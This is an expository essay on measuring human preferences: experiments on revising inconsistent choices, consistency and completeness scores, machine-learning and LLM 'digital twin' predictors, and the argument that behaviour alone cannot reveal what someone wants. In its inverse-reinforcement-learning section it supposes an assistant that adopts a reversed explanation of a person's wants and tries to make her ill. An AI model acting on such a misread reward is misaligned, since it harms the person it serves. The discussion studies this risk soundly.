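Another 112 people saw the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and chances, which hid what the other lottery would have paid on the same draw. Nobody broke the dominance rule, whereas 52% had broken it in the main experiment. People can only try to avoid regret they can foresee, so the violations in the main experiment could have been deliberate. But even a deliberate choice may therefore reveal what someone wants only under one description of her options. For the other three rules, most of the classifiable violations were still intentional.

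### Reconsidering a retirement plan

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball instead asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, without stating any axiom. They described the same investments in several ways. In one version, a plan began with a coin toss. Heads led to an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000 a year, and tails to an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000. In another, the same plan appeared as a 25% chance of $225,000, a 50% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. Among the students who returned for a second session, 26% of choices between such plans had initially differed between the two descriptions.

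Each student then saw two of her conflicting choices on one screen and answered whether it made sense for them to differ. If she thought they should match, she could pick which one to keep. She could also change both or neither. As a check, students answered the same question about some pairs of choices that already agreed. They changed those only 2% of the time, compared with 46% for conflicting pairs, so the question alone was not enough to make them change their answers.

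Each session had two rounds of this, and 237 students returned two to four weeks later for a second session. Over the two sessions, these students' inconsistencies between descriptions fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of the number possible, and their cycles fell from 38.1% to 5.3% of the number possible.

One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Suppose Ana has to choose at 50 between a safe and a risky portfolio. In an expected-utility model, her choice should not depend on whether she turned down a safe plan at 35. About 14% of the students' choices did depend on such a past decision, both at the start and at the end. Some students seem to have thought that what they had given up was relevant, which again resembles Allais's point about the lost million.

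The researchers also estimated the students' relative risk aversion, which is zero for someone who cares only about the average payoff and higher for more cautious people. The typical student started at about 0.67. Someone with that value would find a coin toss between $225,000 and $108,000 a year about as good as a certain $159,000, and so would prefer the coin toss to a certain $150,000.

Reconsideration did not systematically change this estimate, although the estimate was noisy. The variance of the random errors in the model fell by about 70%, as we would expect if the students had a stable attitude to risk all along and were correcting mistakes.

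The raw choices drifted towards the riskier options, which is less reassuring. Benjamin and colleagues explain that, in their model, most students were willing to take these risks from the start, so correcting errors would mean taking more risks. This explanation holds if the model is right, but the model assumes that every student has a utility function of one particular shape and treats any departure from it as error. The model therefore can't be evidence that the departures were errors.

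The students' own explanations are just as ambiguous. When they changed an answer, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38% of the time they chose "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the axioms, arguing that thinking helped the students understand their preferences. Taken literally, though, the second answer describes a new preference that the experiment helped create.

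If revision uncovers a lasting preference, a student's revised choices in the first session should match her revised choices weeks later. They matched 72% of the time, compared with 68% for the choices she made before any revision. Most returning students faced different amounts of money the second time, which would lower the match. Even so, the improvement across weeks was much smaller than the fall in inconsistency within a single session.

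Benjamin and colleagues also regret some details that may have pushed students towards consistency. The instructions pointed out conflicting choices with the wording "In one question you chose ... but in another ...", and students could take "but" as a hint that they had made a mistake. Equivalent options also had the same letter in different descriptions, so students could make their answers agree by matching letters. And since the choices were hypothetical, nobody knows whether the students would invest in line with their revised answers.

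### Scoring a person's consistency

If some people are more consistent than others, researchers could rely more heavily on the more consistent people's choices. Economists measure consistency with the critical cost efficiency index, which reflects how much money a person's inconsistent choices waste.

Suppose Ana spends $10 a week at a café. In the first week, a coffee costs $2 and a cake $1, and she buys four coffees and two cakes. Two coffees and four cakes would have cost only $8, so she seems to prefer what she bought. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and she buys two coffees and four cakes. Four coffees and two cakes would now have cost only $8, so she seems to prefer the reverse. The contradiction disappears if we ignore any saving of up to $2 in $10, which gives her a score of 0.8. Someone who never contradicts herself scores 1. Another measure, the Houtman–Maks index, is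 the largest number of choices that are consistent with one another, which in Ana's case is one out of two.

Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, tested both indices on data from more than 1,600 people. In their own experiments, people divided imaginary money between themselves and their best friend, at exchange rates that varied between questions. In the largest of these, with 148 people, the reliability of the efficiency index was between 0.43 and 0.52 when people repeated the same task, and about 0.4 when the researchers compared different ways of displaying it. Their standard rated reliability below 0.5 as poor and required at least 0.75 for good, which neither index reached in any of the eight datasets.

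Most people chose very consistently, and Nitsch and colleagues tentatively conclude that consistency scores differ too little between people to rank them reliably. The group's average score predicted a person's next score about twice as well as that person's previous score did. A developer therefore can't use these scores to identify people whose choices deserve more trust.

A high score also would not show that someone's choices express what they care about. If Ana always spent all her money on coffee out of habit, she would score a perfect 1.

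Nitsch and colleagues also let 97 people revise some of their earlier choices, without pointing out any inconsistency. Neither consistency nor reliability improved. An earlier experiment by Breig and Feldman found that revision did make choices more consistent, so Nitsch's result may depend on the task. But it fits the suspicion that a chance to revise is often not enough to make choices consistent, and that people change their answers mainly when someone shows them a conflict.

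### What a changed answer is evidence of

A person's sincere wish to obey an axiom does not determine what she prefers. Suppose Ana chooses A and D in the Allais problem, then sees the table of tickets and decides she wants to respect independence. She can follow Savage and switch from D to C, which puts the utility of $1 million above 0.909, or switch from A to B, which puts it below. An assistant managing her money should take fewer risks in the first case than in the second, but the axiom doesn't determine which switch she should make. Only Ana can decide that, and wording and layout can influence her decision just as they could her original choices.

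Ana's revised answer can still be better evidence of what she prefers than her original answers were, because she has now considered both questions together. Researchers can test how much better by varying which choice appears first, giving her the best arguments on each side, and asking again weeks later with the options described differently. Benjamin and colleagues recommend also letting people change a revised answer back. If her revised answer stays the same throughout, it is reasonable to call it her considered preference, whether or not she had it before anyone asked. If it keeps changing, researchers have learned that she can be persuaded to make her choices consistent, and possibly persuaded to make them inconsistent again.

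The tests so far support treating some violations as mistakes, especially cycles and contradictory answers to an identical question, but not the popular Allais choices. Some people give up those choices when they see the axiom, others keep them after hearing the case against them, and many want to keep both the axiom and the choices. Researchers also can't infer much from a refusal to revise. When students in Benjamin and colleagues' study declined to rank options after choosing among them in a cycle, the most common reason they gave was that they didn't know what they preferred.

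## How well models predict human choices

Inconsistent choices can still be predictable. The students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments mostly contradicted themselves in the same direction, so anyone who knew about the effect could have predicted that direction. A model may therefore predict people's choices well even where no utility function fits them. Accuracy depends on both the model and how predictable people's behaviour is.

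### The noise ceiling

Suppose Ana answers 100 questions with two options each, then answers them again and repeats her answer on 80. Like the people Converse studied, she may be guessing on some questions or slightly unreliable on all of them. If she is guessing on some, the best possible model of her would be right 80% of the time. If she is slightly unreliable on all of them, it would be right almost 89% of the time.

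If she has a firm view on 60 questions and guesses on the other 40, a perfect model gets the 60 right and half of the 40, for a total of 80%. If she is equally reliable on every question, she must give her usual answer 88.7% of the time to match her own earlier answers 80% of the time (0.887² + 0.113² ≈ 0.8), and a model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 88.7% of the time. To do better, it would need information about the moment she answers, such as how tired she is.

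Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling. The calculation assumes that her two answers are independent. If she remembers her first answer, she will look more predictable than she is.

### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a score that takes the ceiling into account. It compares a theory with a naive rule and with the best rule that anyone could build from the same information:

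completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

A theory's completeness is the share of the possible reduction in error, relative to guessing, that it achieves. If guessing is wrong on 50% of Ana's questions, the best possible model on 20% and the theory on 26%, the theory's completeness is (50 − 26) / (50 − 20), or 80%.

Fudenberg and colleagues' main example uses 8,906 valuations of 50 gambles by 179 students in Zurich. Under the naive rule, everyone values a gamble at its average payoff. The researchers estimated the lowest achievable error by using the students' mean valuation of each gamble in one part of the data to predict the rest. They tested expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, a descriptive theory by Tversky and Kahneman in which people treat gains and losses differently and distort probabilities.

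| Rule | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Mean valuation of each gamble | 65.58 | 100% |

The best-fitting utility function was almost a straight line, so expected utility theory made nearly the same predictions as comparing average payoffs. Prospect theory predicted choices better largely because it reweights probabilities. In the fitted model, a 5% chance counts as about 10% and a 95% chance as about 70%.

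Prospect theory's completeness was 95%, but it removed only 35% of the naive rule's error. Most of the remaining error came from disagreement between students, which no rule can predict from the gamble alone. Completeness here measures how well a theory predicts the average student. An assistant acting for Ana would need to know how she differs from that average, which the score does not measure.

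The score also depends on the experiment. A leading theory of how people play an unfamiliar game was 68% complete on one set of games, but 97% complete on games in which one move was much better than the others against a random opponent. Fudenberg and colleagues tested theories of how people make up "random" coin tosses, and the best was 24% complete.

Prospect theory had a further advantage in Zurich, because its four adjustable numbers were fitted to the same group of students whose choices it predicted. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) instead took the numbers from earlier research and applied them to the Zurich gambles over gains. Prospect theory kept about two thirds of its completeness, while a rival theory called disappointment aversion kept 3%. A system that predicted new people's choices from the published theory alone would therefore do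 noticeably worse than the fitted results suggest.

### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review, reports that several studies of this kind found economic theories nearly complete on the studies' own data, but that machine learning might still beat the theories with more data. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues had people choose between gambles in 9,831 different pairs, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset, and paid them according to one choice picked at random.

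A neural network given all this data might predict well without teaching anyone much about people. Peterson and colleagues therefore trained a series of networks, each with fewer restrictions than the last:

1. The first network could learn only how much each payoff is worth, as in expected utility. It picked the more popular gamble in 81.4% of pairs.
2. The second could also learn how heavily each probability counts, as in prospect theory. It scored 82.3%.
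3. The third could value a gamble in any way it liked, as long as the other gamble made no difference. It could therefore represent people who break the independence axiom, and its improvement on the second network was larger than the second's on the first.
4. The fourth could use everything about both gambles at once, so it could represent intransitive choices too. It scored 84.8%, and this step brought the largest improvement.

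The last step matters most for measuring preferences because it suggests that the value people put on a gamble depends on what they are comparing it with. Peterson and colleagues found that this effect came mainly from the payoffs, with the amounts offered in one gamble changing how people valued the amounts in the other. If Ana is like this, a researcher who works out what $50 is worth to her from one set of gambles cannot assume the same figure for the next set.

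They then built a simpler theory that does almost as well (84.2%). It combines two utility functions and two ways of weighing probabilities. Losses count more than equal gains in one utility function and the same in the other. The weight on each component depends on features of the two gambles, such as the largest and smallest payoffs. When fitted to individual participants, this theory also had a lower squared error than prospect theory, but only by about 8%.

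Expected utility's 81.4% accuracy here is consistent with its 11% completeness in Zurich, because predicting which of two gambles is more popular is often easy. A rule based on average payoffs would presumably also get most pairs right.

Some of what the networks learned may have been specific to the participants. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) compared the online data with choices from 446 participants in Israeli laboratories. A network trained on the laboratory choices had a squared error of 0.0053 on new laboratory problems and 0.0277 on online ones, about five times as much. Networks trained on the online data also did worse on laboratory problems than on online test problems.

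The online participants split closer to fifty-fifty even when one gamble was plainly better, so Thomas and colleagues suspected that some were guessing. They modified the laboratory network so that some simulated participants guessed and the rest chose more noisily, and its error on the online problems fell from 0.0277 to 0.0153. Careless answers therefore seem to explain more than half of the gap. A system trained on the online choices would correctly predict that people like these pick a clearly worse gamble fairly often, but it would serve them badly if it picked that gamble for them.

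Behavioural theory helps predict choices when data are scarce. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) report a competition to predict choices in 60 new problems after training on 210. The winning entry gave a machine-learning system the predictions of a psychological model called BEAST. The model assumes that people combine a gamble's average payoff with a few mental simulations of how it might turn out. Predicting the next person's choice better than the winning entry did would require observing about 24 other people face the same problem. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came sixteenth out of twenty. The published version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), argues that theory can improve predictions even when data are plentiful.

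### Centaur

Prospect theory covers choices between gambles, but not how people learn or explore. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to build one model for all of these. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions and more than 10 million choices, every one made by the roughly 60,000 participants. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to predict the choices and called the result Centaur.

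Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the participants for testing and scored each model by the probability it had given to what people actually did. The typical probability (converted from logarithms) was 64% for Centaur, 56% for the original Llama and 57% for cognitive models designed for the particular tasks. Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one of the experiments used to compare them.

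The comparison somewhat favoured Centaur. Centaur's predictions use everything a participant has done so far in the session, so they can adjust to that person's habits, while each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody. This difference may explain some of Centaur's lead.

The harder tests used experiments that were missing from the training data. The figures are again the typical probability given to people's actual responses.

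| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar learning task, with magic carpets in place of spaceships | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Repeated choices among three sources of reward (training had included two, and more than three) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, with questions based on a law school admission test | 19% | 15% | none available |

Scores can't be compared across rows, because the tasks allow different numbers of responses. Within each row, training on other experiments improved the predictions. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur also predicted choices well in six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

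Researchers at Zhejiang University argue that Centaur probably overfitted its data and learned patterns of answers rather than what the tasks required, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*. Live Science asked Centaur's developers about the critique but had received no response when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

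Ordinary overfitting should have made Centaur predict poorly in new experiments, but it did fairly well. Those results don't rule out a reliance on people's earlier choices, however. In a long session, a model can predict well from patterns in those choices, such as returning to whichever option was rewarded last time, with little need for the instructions. Relying on such patterns would be a serious handicap for a system that has to predict how someone will react to a new situation from a description alone, though not for predicting that person's hundredth choice in a game.

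*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects instead that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought and could learn to fit almost any regular data, human or not. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur predicted human responses in one set of games with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent's with only 35%. That shows that the trained model is tuned to people, but not whether the same training could have fitted non-human data. People who only want forecasts may not mind the missing mechanism, but without one it is hard to tell in advance where the forecasts will stop working.

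### Imitating particular people

Centaur's training data contain little about who the participants were. Other researchers instruct a language model to answer as a particular person would. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants then filled in surveys and played economic games for money, and did both again two weeks later. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate the participants.

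The model predicted people's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. It never saw a person's answer to the question it was predicting.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
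| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts helped very little, but the interviews and surveys clearly improved predictions. The interview contained the answer in about one case in ten, and in about four in ten it contained evidence the model could reason from. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. A two-hour interview may be longer than necessary, since accuracy fell only to 67.1% when Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript.

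Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by people's agreement with themselves. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) notes that an earlier version of the study scored 85% on this measure. The best simulation in the table scores 92%, but predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75%. The formula for completeness subtracts that baseline. The best simulation then covers 13.5 of the 20.2 percentage points between the accuracy of the most common answer and people's own consistency, or 67%. Even 67% is probably too high, because the noise ceiling can be higher than a person's agreement with herself, as it was in Ana's second case.

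Simulations of this kind are usually called "digital twins", and other studies of them have had less encouraging results. In the large set of tests in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model with no information about the person, and their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the person's real answers. However, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), another project built twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to 500 questions and reported an accuracy of about 72%, which is 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again.

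Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of score. Suppose 90% of people say yes to a question. A digital twin that always says yes is 90% accurate but cannot identify who will say no. A model can score high accuracy by predicting the answers most people share, whereas a correlation across people depends on how they differ. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality, found that many models' predictions stayed close to the population average or to the models' own defaults, so a low average error was not evidence that they had captured any individual's personality. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only to a limited extent.

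Park and colleagues checked for this problem. They compared each simulation with the real person and with a generic simulation that had no information about that person. Simulations given only demographics agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Simulations given interviews and surveys agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. So a language model can pick up something individual about people's attitudes if it has enough material about them.

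The training that makes language models useful as assistants may make them worse at predicting human choices. *Synthetic Personalities* describes Psych-201, a successor to Centaur's dataset. Researchers used Psych-201 to show that post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, systematically makes models behave less like people. Asking an ordinary chatbot to adopt a persona did not improve its predictions of individuals on those tests.

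### When the choice is real or unfamiliar

The interviews did not help predict choices in five games that Park and colleagues had participants play for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's choices differed from their own choices two weeks later by 0.21 on average. Predicting that each person would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and the simulation that used both the interview and the surveys had an error of 0.29. A smaller model trained on other participants' choices reduced the error to 0.24, but only by predicting the same choice for nearly everyone.

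The simulated participants played more like the income-maximising agents of economic theory than the real participants did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves and what they say they value, but may not show how they act under particular incentives. That would fit the weak link between how people describe their attitudes to risk and how they behave in tasks.

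Simulations also exaggerate how far a change in circumstances moves people. Participants and their simulations both completed five published experiments, and the best-informed simulations typically showed effects 4.9 times too large. The simulated effects were larger where the real ones were larger (the correlation was 0.92), but five experiments are too few to show that this holds generally. An assistant that relied on such a simulation might correctly predict that Ana would react badly to some change at work but greatly overestimate how badly.

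None of these studies tested predictions of life-changing decisions, like emigrating or having a risky operation. Even the noise ceiling for such decisions is unknown, because nobody can have Ana make the choice, forget it, and make it again under the same conditions. She will also face most such decisions only once or twice, so a model has few of her earlier choices to learn from and must rely on other people's choices, theory, or what she says about herself.

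## Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a model that could predict everything a person would do in every situation would not be enough to work out what that person wants. Their argument concerns inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that looks for a reward function to explain someone's behaviour. Economists have attempted much the same thing since the 1980s, as Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Both fields usually assume that people choose rationally, apart from some random noise, but even under that assumption more than one reward function fits the same behaviour.

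### When the person makes no mistakes

Suppose Ana keeps cake in the fridge and eats some at bedtime on 80% of nights. One reward function that fits her behaviour gives each action the natural logarithm of its probability, which is −0.22 for eating the cake and −1.61 for leaving it. Rawat and Rust point out that this method fits any behaviour perfectly. Under this reward function, Ana never thinks about tomorrow. A second reward function, in which she loves cake but hates waking up sluggish, could fit the same nights equally well.

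The two reward functions make different predictions when circumstances change. If a baker invented a cake that left people fresh in the morning, the second would predict that Ana eats it more often, and the first would still predict 80%. Watching her in different circumstances can therefore resolve the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to identify a rational person's rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. Another remedy is to fix the reward of one action in advance. Researchers who studied readers of serialised fiction set the reward for quitting to zero, and could then estimate how much the readers valued each new episode.

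Both remedies also require the researcher to know what people expect to happen. Most studies assume that people's expectations are correct. If Ana eats cake because she wrongly thinks it helps her sleep, researchers who make this assumption will mistake her belief for a taste for cake. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines the related problem of predicting the range of actions an AI system might take when observers can only partly identify its beliefs about the world.

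### A planner and a reward function

Someone who loses at chess usually wanted to win, so an observer who assumes that people always get what they want will misread them. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore describe a person with two objects. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation:

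π = p(R)

The planner contains all of Ana's skill, biases and lapses. The observer must work out both p and R from π alone. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows all of π and exactly how the world works, so watching Ana further would add nothing.

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function it receives and always returns π. Ana's behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

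The same point in terms of probability is that

P(π | R) = sum over all planners p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

To judge how well a reward function explains Ana, the observer needs P(p), the probability of each planner before seeing any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this need to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

Suppose Ana eats cake every night, and every morning says she wishes she hadn't. Most people would think that she wants to feel well but gives in to temptation. Here are that explanation and four alternatives. A lower-case g marks a "greedy" planner, which considers only immediate reward.

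| Explanation | What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: (p, R) | Mainly to feel well, and a little to eat cake | Sensibly by day, but she gives in at night |
| Fixed habits: (p_π, 0) | Nothing | She eats cake at night and complains in the morning, whatever the reward |
| Perfect maximiser: (p_g, R_π) | To do exactly what she does, including complaining | She always takes the action with the highest reward |
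| Perfect minimiser: (−p_g, −R_π) | To do anything except what she does | She always takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Ordinary, reversed: (−p, −R) | Mainly to feel ill, and a little to avoid cake | She runs the ordinary planner on the opposite of her wants |

The reward function R_π gives 1 to whatever Ana does and 0 to everything else. The planner −p reverses the sign of a reward function and then does what p would do, so the two minus signs cancel and −p(−R) = p(R).

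All five explanations predict that she will eat the cake and complain the next morning, but they give an assistant different goals. If it accepted the ordinary explanation, it might offer to stop buying cake. If it assumed she was a perfect maximiser, it would keep the fridge full and not act on her complaints. If it accepted the reversed explanation, it would try to make her ill.

### How much a wrong guess could cost

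Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage by regret, the reward an assistant loses by not following the best policy for Ana's true reward function. They use a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its worst-case regret over all reward functions is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The factor of one half comes from hedging. Suppose the assistant's only decision is whether to leave the cake in the fridge or throw it out. The worst possible regret is 2, when it picks an option worth −1 to Ana over one worth 1. Always throwing the cake out risks that regret, because her reward function could make this the wrong choice. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected regret to 1, and no other strategy does better.

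The bound shows that behaviour cannot exclude a disaster, not that one is likely. One NeurIPS reviewer thought this part of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) added little to Everitt's theorem, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasise their argument about simplicity.

### Why simplicity does not help

Physicists also have to choose between theories that fit the same data. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short essay on the theorem, describes a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly where Einstein's equations would send it. We can reject the angels because they complicate the theory for no gain. Believing in them would make no practical difference, because the predictions are the same. But the choice between explanations of a person's behaviour makes a large practical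 difference, because an AI system would act on whichever explanation of their preferences it accepted.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. An explanation of Ana's behaviour, π, consists of a planner and a reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives π, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program that produces π. "Ana does π and wants nothing" adds only a few lines of code to that program, and the explanations that treat her as a perfect maximiser or a perfect minimiser are almost as short. These three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.

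The ordinary explanation has to be longer because it must also specify how far each of Ana's actions falls short of what she wants, which her behaviour does not reveal. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. To describe one of these people fully, we would have to say how much of each price was an error. Suppose an observer halves the prior probability of an explanation for every extra bit of program. An explanation that is only 20 bits longer than its rivals then starts out about a million times less likely, and observing more of Ana's behaviour cannot change that ratio, because the rivals predict her behaviour just as well.

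Simplicity is no better at excluding the reversed explanation, which is the ordinary one with two extra minus signs.

Some of these steps fall short of proof. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the ordinary explanation of Ana is the single character 0. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such tricks by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which it takes little code to reverse a sign or apply a planner to a reward function. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, though it is hard to think of a language in everyday use that would fail this test.

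The paper only conjectures that the ordinary explanation is longer. It supports this by noting that people from different cultures explain the same actions differently, that people disagree about the right answer to the Allais problem, and that thousands of years of thinking about rationality have not produced a simple rule for separating values from mistakes. The disagreements are good evidence that behaviour does not show which explanation is right. The long search is weaker evidence, because a rule can be short and still hard to find. The NeurIPS reviewer called an earlier version of this step a strong assumption without justification, but found the reply convincing.

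Preferences make descriptions shorter, but this does not rule out the "fixed habits" explanation. If we describe a hockey match by separating what each team wants from how it plays, we need to change only one detail when the teams switch ends. The shortest description of Ana's behaviour can use the same shortcut, and the "fixed habits" explanation then contains it too, without calling any part of it a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the problem remains if simplicity is measured by a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complicated would exclude the three simple rivals, but not a mixture that treats Ana as a creature of habit in some situations and a perfect maximiser in the rest.

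### Normative assumptions

To infer preferences from behaviour, an observer also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. No amount of observation can supply these assumptions.

These assumptions need not be controversial. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game. With the reward function fixed, they could use the direction of the serves to infer what players believed about their chances, and they attributed poor choices to false beliefs. Nobody would seriously suggest that the players had correct beliefs and were trying to lose. In the example of Ana's cake, no rules define winning, so the assumption about what she wants has to come from somewhere else.

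One possible source is other people's judgment. Most people who heard about Ana would say that her mistake was eating the cake rather than regretting it. An AI system could learn from many judgments like this if its developers had decided to treat them as evidence about her values. A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* shows how much depends on that decision. We might want a system to notice that a man who drinks coffee every morning would rather not need it. But people who try heroin go on to behave as if they want it, so a system with a different idea of what counts as a mistake could conclude that people who have never tried heroin are wrong to avoid it.

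Asking Ana what she wants does not solve the problem, because answering a question is also behaviour. Her policy π already includes her reply to every survey that anyone could give her, so the theorem applies to her answers too. All five explanations in the table predict that she will say she regrets the cake, and they differ only in what this shows. Survey answers become evidence about her reward function only if the observer assumes something about speech, for instance that people usually report what they want sincerely and accurately.

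That assumption is much easier to accept than perfect rationality, and it is often good enough. For example, a host can find out whether a guest would like tea by asking, without a theory of how the guest makes decisions. But the assumption fails in some of the cases where a system would most need it. The men in the photograph experiment sincerely explained choices they had not made, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's students chose one bet while putting a higher price on the other. The students gave both the choice and the price in answer to a researcher's questions, so a rule to believe what people say does not determine which one to believe. Asking people to identify their own mistakes is only a partial solution, because Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants often left a conflict as it was.

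### Looking inside

Ana's brain could also provide evidence of her preferences. Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access to an agent. With black-box access, an observer can find out what the agent does in any situation. White-box access also shows the algorithm that produces the behaviour, and structured white-box access adds labels for the algorithm's parts, such as "beliefs" and "preferences". Many algorithms can produce the same behaviour, and an observer can label the parts of any one algorithm in many ways.

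Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show how opposite preferences can lead to the same action. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the last two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation.

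Someone who could read Alice's algorithm might be able to tell which of two versions she was using. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But this works only if we know that the quantity in the algorithm is her estimated chance of winning. In a computer program, we might learn this from the variable's name, if we trust the programmer. Neurons have no names, so a researcher who labels them needs a reason for each label.

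Preferences might also not correspond to any part of the brain's mechanism. Ana's brain might contain processes a, b, c and d, while her preferences are some function f(a, b, c, d) that exists only in the minds of the people trying to understand her. A complete map of her brain would then not include the kind of utility function that Muehlhauser and Helm hoped to extract. Researchers would have to choose f themselves, which would be another normative assumption.

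Armstrong accepts that preferences are a way of interpreting people, but thinks that one interpretation might stand out once we make enough assumptions. For example, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, and a red face and shouting usually mean anger. Each assumption rules out some interpretations. In the optimistic case, a few assumptions would let a system work out the rest. In the pessimistic case, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even a long list of examples would not separate them. No experiment has yet shown which case we are in.

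### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers choose a planner and hope it is close enough. More data will not necessarily correct for a badly chosen planner. As Steinhardt and Evans observe, machine learning is good at predicting observable quantities but offers less assurance about hidden ones, such as a reward function.

Researchers usually model people as planners who make random errors. This model fails when the mistake is systematic, like Ana's habitual burgers. In 2015, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman proposed inferring people's mistakes and preferences together, using a model that allows for biases such as overvaluing the near future.

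Suppose Ana must choose between eating cake at 11 pm and having a good morning at 7 am the next day. The cake is worth 6 to her and the good morning 10, but she divides the value of anything t hours away by 1 + t/4. At 7 am on the day of the choice, the cake is 16 hours away and worth 1.2, while the good morning is 24 hours away and worth 1.4, so she plans not to eat the cake. At 11 pm, the cake is worth 6 and the good morning, now eight hours away, is worth only 3.3, so she eats it. An observer who assumes that her errors are random will see her eat cake night after night and conclude that she values it more than a good morning. If the observer considers this kind of discounting, they can explain both her plans and her lapses, and will conclude that she values the good morning more.

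The second observer is probably right, but Ana's choices don't prove it. They fit equally well with her tastes changing during the day, so that she truly wants the cake at 11 pm and truly wants to avoid it at 7 am. The evening choice counts as the mistake in the discounting model because the model's designer built it that way.

Any such model will also be somewhat inaccurate. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a nearly correct model does not lead to a nearly correct reward function. When actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, one can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose inferred reward function is badly wrong. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset,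 which looks more like sabotage than a human bias.

Hong and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average difference between the person's behaviour and the model

The difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Halving this divergence halves the upper bound on the squared error. The result holds only if behaviour depends on the reward in a regular way, called strong log-concavity, and c measures how strongly this condition holds. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further must never make her switch back. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy the condition, but that a simple navigation problem can violate it.

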